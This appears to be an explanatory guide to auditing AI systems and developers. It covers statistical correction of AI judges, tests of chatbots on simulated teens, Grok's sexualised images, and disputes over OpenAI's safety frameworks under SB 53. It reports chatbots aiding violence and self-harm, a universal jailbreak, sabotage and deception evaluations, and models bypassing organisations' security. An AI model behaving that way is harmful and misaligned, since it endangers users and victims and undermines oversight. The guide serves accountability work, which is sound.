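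Asking more questions also catches more chatbots that break the rule. A chatbot that breaks a rule in 10% of its replies has a 41% chance of failing a five-question test and a 65% chance of failing a ten-question one, so failure rates from tests of different lengths aren't comparable. It helps to report the share of replies that broke the rule alongside the share of apps that failed, and to have a person read every flagged reply. An auditor could also fail an app only if at least two of its ten replies break the rule. Under the same 2% assumption, that cuts the share of compliant chatbots flagged from 18% to 1.6%, though it will miss apps that break the rule only rarely.

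### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, also works for AI judges, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, which is the share of compliant replies it leaves alone:

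true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 30 of 1,000 replies, and a human check has put its sensitivity at 90% and its specificity at 98%. The corrected violation rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1%. About 11 replies broke the rule. The judge caught about ten of them and wrongly flagged about 20 others. An auditor who reported the raw 3% would overstate the violation rate nearly threefold. If the same judge had flagged 500 replies, the correction would raise the rate from 50% to 54.5%, because missed violations would outnumber false alarms.

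A classifier's false positives and false negatives sometimes nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 skills with known answers, the classifier's sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates gives 26.5%.

Rare violations are the hardest to measure. When only 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). The paper recommends testing the judge that flags content on items drawn the same way as the audit's sample. A judge that does well on easy examples may do much worse on the content being audited.

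The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator shrinks and small mistakes in the estimated error rates change the result a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that an auditor who uses one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. No formula can correct for a judge that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in AI agents' conversations. On one set of conversations, the judge reported a defect rate of zero, which gives no information about the true rate.

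### Why the same test can give different results

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If 5% of its replies to a question violate the developer's policy, an auditor who asks once will miss the problem 95% of the time. The auditor would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Each attempt should start a new conversation, since earlier messages affect later replies. Auditors should also ask different questions, because repeating one shows only how the chatbot handles that question.

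Developers also change their models without announcing it. Programmers who use a model through an API, a channel for automated requests, can often choose a dated version, but a consumer app may switch to a new model on any day. An auditor who tests an app can record the date and any version name, finish each round of tests quickly, and rerun a fixed set of questions later to see what has changed.

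The app and the API can behave differently even on the same day, because the app adds its own instructions, filters and memory of past conversations. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, is an extreme case. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that the product is a set of settings, classifiers and features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers' accounts, not a separate app or model. A tester who told the API "I am 13" would miss all of them. The institute, which belongs to the media-rating group Common Sense Media, therefore tests with real accounts that have a set age. It concedes that this is slow and that a researcher with a test account still isn't a teenager. The API remains the better place to test rules for businesses, because most businesses build on it.

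### Chatbots that think they are talking to a 13-year-old

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one concerned with self-harm, one with eating disorders and one with drugs. It used 20 set prompts for each. More than half of the 1,200 responses were harmful (Vilcarino, 2025, *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time*). The Associated Press reviewed over three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings and then provided detailed, personal plans (PBS News, 2025). A Seattle radio newsroom ran its own test and confirmed some of CCDH's claims (MyNorthwest, *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to simulated teens in minutes*).

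The 1,200 responses came from only 60 prompts, or about 20 responses each. They show well how much ChatGPT's answers varied, but they cover a narrow range of what teenagers might ask. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) also notes that OpenAI required ChatGPT users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's consent, but checked neither age nor consent.

CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the 18 scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots helped plan violence in more than half of their responses. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most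 of the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

Since every chatbot faced the same scenarios, the results show that refusing was technically possible. Without matched adult accounts, however, we can't tell whether the stated age made any difference. A chatbot could also have scored well by refusing every question about violence, including a pupil's homework question about an assassination. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in a test of parental controls by measuring how often a chatbot app blocked harmless conversations as well as how often it let harmful ones through. They used a child's account in the ordinary app and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

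The test of ChatGPT for Teens was also useful because it compared replies from before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, and after the launch it sent the same prompts from the same kinds of account. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play and more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But where clinical reviewers thought a reply should mention a crisis service, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* by Fowler (2026), who works for the institute. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

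A comparison over time can't separate the effect of the new teen mode from the effects of other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT that summer. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped. If hotline referrals had fallen equally for adults, the teen mode would not be the cause. Sample size also matters, because chance alone would produce a fall from 33% to 23% about one time in eight with 100 relevant replies in each round, but almost never with 500.

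The testers also checked two promises about accounts. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages and moves likely minors to the teen version. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13, but OpenAI never moved those accounts to the teen version. Parents are also supposed to receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and none triggered an alert. They received only four alerts, all from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

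OpenAI replied that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company didn't disclose until after the tests that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. This is a serious objection to the findings about some of the missing alerts, although Fowler says that alerts also failed well after that period. The delay doesn't explain the results on age estimates, which involved no parental controls. OpenAI can presumably see when each control became active, so it could give the times instead of saying "may have". Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, so the term "outside auditor" doesn't quite fit it, though the funding evidently didn't soften its verdict.

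### Grok after the new restrictions

At the end of 2025, X users were asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated, 53% of which showed people in minimal clothing. On 14 January X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

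By 13–14 January the share had already fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Safeguards probably caused much of the fall, but the share also depends on who requests images and what they request. After 9 January, X let only paying subscribers generate images. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before that change and virtually all of them afterwards.

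To measure how often a chatbot refuses prohibited requests, an auditor has to know what it was asked. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters made the requests themselves. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another, to avoid using pictures of strangers, and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, telling it that the person did not consent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time.

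Reuters could not tell whether the fall from 82% to 67% came from a new model, a new policy or chance. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would still appear about 15% of the time. Grok produced no sexualised image in 24 cases, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In the others it gave no answer, showed an error message or drew somebody else, so some of the apparent refusals may have been malfunctions.

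Whether X kept its promise depends on what the promise covered. X's changes included a block on sexualised images in Grok's public posts, and Reuters found that the flood of such images there had stopped. Grok's own website and app were still far more permissive. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The next day, Euronews made a single request, which Grok refused, describing its new restrictions. One refusal is weak evidence of enforcement, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is even weaker evidence. xAI replied to both Reuters and Euronews with the message "Legacy media lies".

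In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the material became unavailable after Wired asked about it. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it promoted robust protections while knowingly failing to block such images. According to O’Shei's *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (2026), Virginia's filing cites an outside estimate from CCDH that Grok produced three million sexualised images in ten days, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

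### Uploading AI-made pictures to see who labels them

Several large companies have promised to label AI-made images and videos on their platforms. An auditor can test this promise by uploading AI-made media and checking whether the platforms label them. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 test posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label media from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress, while Google and LinkedIn did not respond.

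Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

Many AI tools attach Content Credentials, a standard form of metadata that records how a file was made. A label can be missing because the tool didn't attach this metadata, the upload removed it, or the platform read it but showed users nothing. Meta's own AI website apparently attached none. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Results also depended on the type of device used for the upload. Checking each file for metadata before uploading it, and trying the same file from a phone and a computer,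 would show where the label was lost. Uploading real photographs as well would reveal false positives.

Company figures can't replace this test. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts more than 360 million labelled items that people saw on Facebook in 29 days of October 2024, but it doesn't count the AI-made items that had no label.

### What happens to the account

Outsiders know least about how developers act against accounts. Before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT for possible links to violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps*. OpenAI had acted on its policy, but outsiders could not have discovered the ban by testing ChatGPT's replies. The enforcement totals that some developers publish don't describe individual cases.

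Auditors can at least record what happens to their own accounts. The custom GPT test involved 3,910 questions, many of them requests for forbidden help, and logging any warnings or bans would have taken almost no extra work. To interpret a ban, auditors also need accounts that send harmless questions at the same speed and in the same numbers. If the developer bans both groups, it has probably detected the automation. If it bans only the accounts that asked for forbidden help, it is probably enforcing its usage policy. If it bans neither, the result is hard to interpret, because developers seldom promise to ban everyone who breaks a rule and may consider a refusal sufficient.

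## Scoring AI developers against their voluntary commitments

To check whether a developer guards its models against theft or warns other companies about new dangers, outsiders mostly have to read what the company has published and score it against the pledge, because a test account can't reveal either practice. Four researchers did this for all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. Their study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, includes enough detail to show where such scores go wrong.

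### From a pledge to a score

The auditor first turns the pledge into yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and sets a cut-off date for evidence. The auditor then collects evidence on every company and scores each indicator. After the companies have had a chance to point out anything missing, the auditor publishes the scoring sheet with a reason for every score.

The researchers turned eight commitments to the White House into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside tests. They started with blog posts, technical reports and policies, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The whole team settled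 disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The researchers call this agreement substantial, but corrected for chance it is only about 0.51, below the usual minimum of 0.667. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

One of the clearer pledges concerns bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws. The companies promised to "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", and the indicator measures whether each company did so. Adobe scored 1 because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce cited a bounty programme meant to prevent AI-powered cyber threats as progress on its commitments, but it scored 0 because it did not say that the programme covered its own AI systems.

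That zero follows from the scoring rule, but it doesn't show that Salesforce's programme excluded AI. An email to the company might have clarified whether it did, but the study doesn't mention giving companies a chance to respond.

The researchers also scored two alternatives in the pledge as separate indicators. The companies promised either to set up new bounties, contests or prizes, or to add AI to their existing programmes. Adobe got only 50% for this commitment, although the pledge required just one of the two. Five companies lost a point this way. Giving full marks for either option would raise the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%. Anyone can make this correction, because the researchers published every score.

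### What the 16 companies scored

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. The average is 53% in one version of the study and 54% in the abstract of the published version. The company scores listed in the text average 52.5%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
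|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score for securing them is 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in the detailed scores, with ten at zero. The averages differ because Palantir has zero in the abstract's count and full marks in the detailed scores. The researchers gave it full marks because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models and so had no such weights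 to guard. It would be better to leave Palantir out, which gives an average of 18% for the other 15 companies.

The highest score in the table is also inflated by points given to companies for a commitment that didn't apply to them. Eight companies made no audio or image models but got full credit for marking the output of such models. Without the four indicators on marking output, Salesforce's overall score would fall from 50% to 42%.

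The overall average also depends on how many indicators the researchers divided each commitment into. Public reporting has seven and bug bounties have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If every commitment counted equally, the average would be 49%.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Membership earned a company up to two of the 30 points, which explains at most seven percentage points of the gap. Members may take safety more seriously, or may just be better at documenting what they do.

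A stricter auditor would also check which models the pledge covered. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises only about models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. The researchers instead scored each company on its flagship model, which is a sensible way to compare companies, but a company that never built a model above that threshold could argue that it had promised very little.

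### Disclosure and conduct

The main objection to the study is that it measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. The researchers accept that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies by their public disclosures, because the companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency. They add that every weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more without making their model weights easier to steal.

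The scoring sheet allows a rough test of this answer. Of its 224 zeros, only 40 concern public reporting, the one commitment that obliged companies to publish anything. In those 40 cases, failing to disclose breaks the commitment. The other 184 show only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Their answer therefore justifies criticising the companies for secrecy, but not claiming that they broke their commitments in those 184 cases. "No public evidence found" would be a fairer label than "failed".

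The scores for weight security show that a zero can be misleading. Anthropic lost a point because its policy described access controls without specifying that they covered model weights. Meta scored zero for the whole commitment, but the researchers scored it on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, and the pledge covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Meta presumably had some of those too, but outsiders can't check how well it protected them.

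High scores can also be misleading. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Google and Meta also got full marks for marking AI-made media, but when the publication Indicator later uploaded such media to their platforms, both often failed to label output from their own tools. Labelling posts is a slightly different promise from marking files, but these failures are still a good reason to prefer direct tests where possible.

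### The election accord

The researchers' answer works better when the companies have promised transparency. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI-made election content. One of its eight commitments was to be transparent with the public. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which reviewed what the signatories had reported in reply to a US senator, on the accord's website and in reply to the center.

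The Brennan Center (2025) emailed Amazon on 18 December 2024 and asked for a statement before 16 January. That was enough time to find a few documents, even with the holidays, but only 12 of the 27 companies replied. 85% had given some information to the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whom companies may find harder to ignore than a research institute.

The center rated each commitment as met, partly met, not met, or "not applicable" if a company's products made it irrelevant. For example, it did not expect the chip designer Arm to have rules for election posts. This is better than giving companies credit for commitments that don't apply to them.

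The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix to the review, shows how much the ratings depended on what companies reported. About 65% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. A company could get eight such ratings for one missing report, although this was evidence only that it had broken its transparency commitment. Google got "partly met" for educating the public when it described its work in general terms on the accord's website, but "met" when it told the senator about specific projects, including €25 million for media literacy. The center used each company's best rating in the final table.

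The center accepted all these claims as true but said outsiders often couldn't verify them. It suggested that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, much as the Counter Extremism Project had proposed for social media platforms. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (June 2026) warned that "policies are not enough" and asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections.

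### The Seoul tracker

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to score because the companies promised to publish a safety framework by a particular date. The Midas Project (2025) checked the 16 original signatories after the deadline of 10 February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

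These letter grades combine whether a company published a framework on time with whether the framework is any good. An auditor should score the two separately, because the first is a matter of fact and the second is partly a matter of opinion. The Midas Project thought that even OpenAI's and Microsoft's risk thresholds were vague. Some companies also published late, so a tracker should show each company's score at the deadline next to its current score. Otherwise a company that published six months late will eventually look the same as one that published on time.

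Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, looked only at the second question. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company can score highly on such a scale by making a strong promise, whether or not it keeps it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than the other scorecards. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the areas they knew best.

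| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 points short of a C+.

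All five companies that answered the institute's survey scored higher than the four that didn't. This could mean the Index rewards disclosure, especially since answering the survey is one of its indicators. It could also mean companies that care about safety are more willing to answer questions about it. The survey can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai answered it and scored almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. The institute acknowledges it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

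The Index also measures more than whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can lose credit for not signing even if it never promised to sign. That may be reasonable in a safety rating, but it would be out of place in an enforcement audit.

A broader rating has the advantage that it can penalise a company for withdrawing a promise. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A scorecard based only on current commitments would not count these changes, and a company could even raise its score by deleting the promises it found hardest to keep. An auditor can avoid that problem by listing withdrawn pledges separately.

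Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This matters more here than in the White House study because the reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one harsh reviewer pulled an average down. A panel equally strict with everyone would lower all the grades without changing the order, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. Publishing the individual grades without names would help, as would adding a reviewer who is less worried about AI.

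Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. It argued that these customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, such as the one for whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. That is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, and the Index still advises it to publish a full safety framework, which a company can do even if it releases its models' weights.

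### Scoring the pledges of 2026

By July 2026 the US government was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a wider accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

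The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether these work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump also promised to name somebody to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

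Other pledges could be harder to score. For example, a group of companies might promise to have outsiders test their models "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents, without setting deadlines.

Outsiders can turn parts of both the US accord and this invented pledge into indicators:

| Pledge | Yes-or-no question | Can outsiders answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls (US) | Has the company published a list of its controls? | Yes, but a list doesn't show that the controls work |
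| Independent auditor (US) | Has the company hired an auditor that sells it no other services? | Only if the company names the auditor and discloses their other contracts |
| Board committee (US) | Does a committee's written remit include the auditors' reports? | Often, if the company's shares trade publicly |
| Outside testing (invented) | Did an outside group test the model before release? | Often, but "no" may not break the promise |
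| Incident alerts (invented) | Did the company send an alert after a serious incident? | Only if the company or a recipient says so |

The commitment to a board committee is the easiest of these to score. "Robust" is too vague to score, and "where appropriate" would let each company decide when the promise applies. "Independent" needs a definition, and the DSA's ban on auditors who sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months would be a reasonable basis for one.

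Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said companies would have to make the US commitments "more specific". Without waiting for that, auditors can announce now that they will score the six companies on, say, the first anniversary of the accord, and publish their questions in advance. A company that has not named an auditor by then will not necessarily have broken its commitment, but it will have to explain what it did during the year.

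Incident alerts are harder to score because outsiders usually don't know that an incident has happened, but the people who receive an alert can help. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, including cases where models had bypassed an organisation's security. An auditor could ask those organisations when the notice arrived and compare that date with the date of the incident. This would show how promptly OpenAI warned the organisations it notified, but not whether it should have notified others.

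## Comparing a model release with the developer's safety framework

A scorecard covers many companies at once, so it can't examine any single promise closely. An auditor can go deeper by checking whether the developer of one new model did what its own safety framework requires. Most of the evidence is in the system card, the report the developer publishes with the model, so the auditor doesn't need an account or the company's permission.

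### Trigger, duty, evidence

The auditor starts with the version of the framework in force on the day of the release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives the company 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons, so the public version may be out of date. Archives help auditors find smaller edits. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that OpenAI changed the framework's web page between 2 and 4 September, around the time it released its GPT-6 Astra model, but the recorded changes affected only links to related articles.

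The next step is to list the framework's triggers, which are conditions such as a model becoming able to automate cyberattacks, and the duty each one creates for the developer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 frameworks. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, so most include at least one duty worth checking.

Some duties in a safety framework are weaker than they look. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed what OpenAI's main framework allows, demands, encourages and discourages. The table of safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeatedly uses the word "require", but the heading above those requirements calls them "guidelines", and OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the internal safety group that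 applies them. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say publicly that it is doing so and meet some other conditions. An auditor should list such exceptions beside the duties.

For each duty, the auditor copies the matching passage from the system card or records that there is none. Missing evidence doesn't prove a breach, so the auditor finally asks the company where the evidence is and publishes its answer.

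### What SB 53 changed

Before 2026, a mismatch between a framework and a system card was mainly an embarrassment for the developer. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires the largest AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

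An outsider who finds that a developer ignored its own framework may therefore have found a breach of the law, and can send the comparison to California's attorney general. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the Seoul tracker, has made most of the public allegations of this kind.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low bar because companies choose their own plan, may change it, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball sees this flexibility as a possible strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements the law. Those choices also matter outside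 California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex case

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The version of the framework then in force, from April 2025, listed four duties for models at the High level.

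| Duty at High cyber capability | What the system card contains |
|---|---|
| Security controls | A short description of access controls, monitoring and other protections |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks, with test results |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | An admission that current monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report |
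| Contributions to cyberdefence | A programme that gives trusted defenders more access, and free security tools for some open-source projects |

Finding a matching passage doesn't show that the safeguards were good enough. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a message that gets around a model's safeguards on many requests. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on about 78% of the forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI still considered the risk from jailbreaks "sufficiently minimized", partly because its monitoring could catch users who got through. The framework leaves that judgment to the company, so an auditor can criticise the judgment but will struggle to call it a breach of the framework.

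The public dispute concerned the third duty, which begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving the developer or sabotaging research. The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered this duty and that OpenAI had not carried it out. The system card largely supports the second claim. OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm.

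OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous". In a note in the system card, it said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

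The Midas Project's reading of the framework is the more natural one, though the text doesn't completely settle the matter. The duty itself doesn't mention autonomy, although the same entry does specify conditions such as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's reading also makes the duty nearly redundant, because a separate table, in its row on long-range autonomy, already calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. OpenAI's reading has some support from the phrase "in conjunction with" in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that an autonomous model could bypass OpenAI's controls. A reader could reasonably assume that the duty exists only to address that risk.

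Outside commentators mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. All three were commenting after the accusation had been made. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more useful because it was written only to summarise the new rules. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably".

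Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust tests for this, and the system card contains evidence on both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. But the model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, and it failed every task in one set of multi-stage cyber scenarios run by the security firm Irregular.

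OpenAI handled these doubts inconsistently. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, yet it didn't apply the safeguards against misalignment. As the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI could at least have clarified its rule before releasing the model.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI named the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 as its framework under SB 53, so auditors had a second set of rules to check. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not assign any of the new framework's risk tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

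The framework commits OpenAI to less than Forlini describes. She writes that OpenAI must rate every new model from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. She also writes that each tier comes with its own mitigations. In the framework, OpenAI says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines none for harmful manipulation and calls most of those for loss of control "exploratory". The tables describe each tier and give examples, but they don't list mitigations for it. OpenAI also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, which need not include a tier number.

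The missing number matters little for cyber offence, because the new framework's Tier 3 and the older framework's Critical level have almost identical definitions. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, so readers can work out that it belongs in Tier 3.

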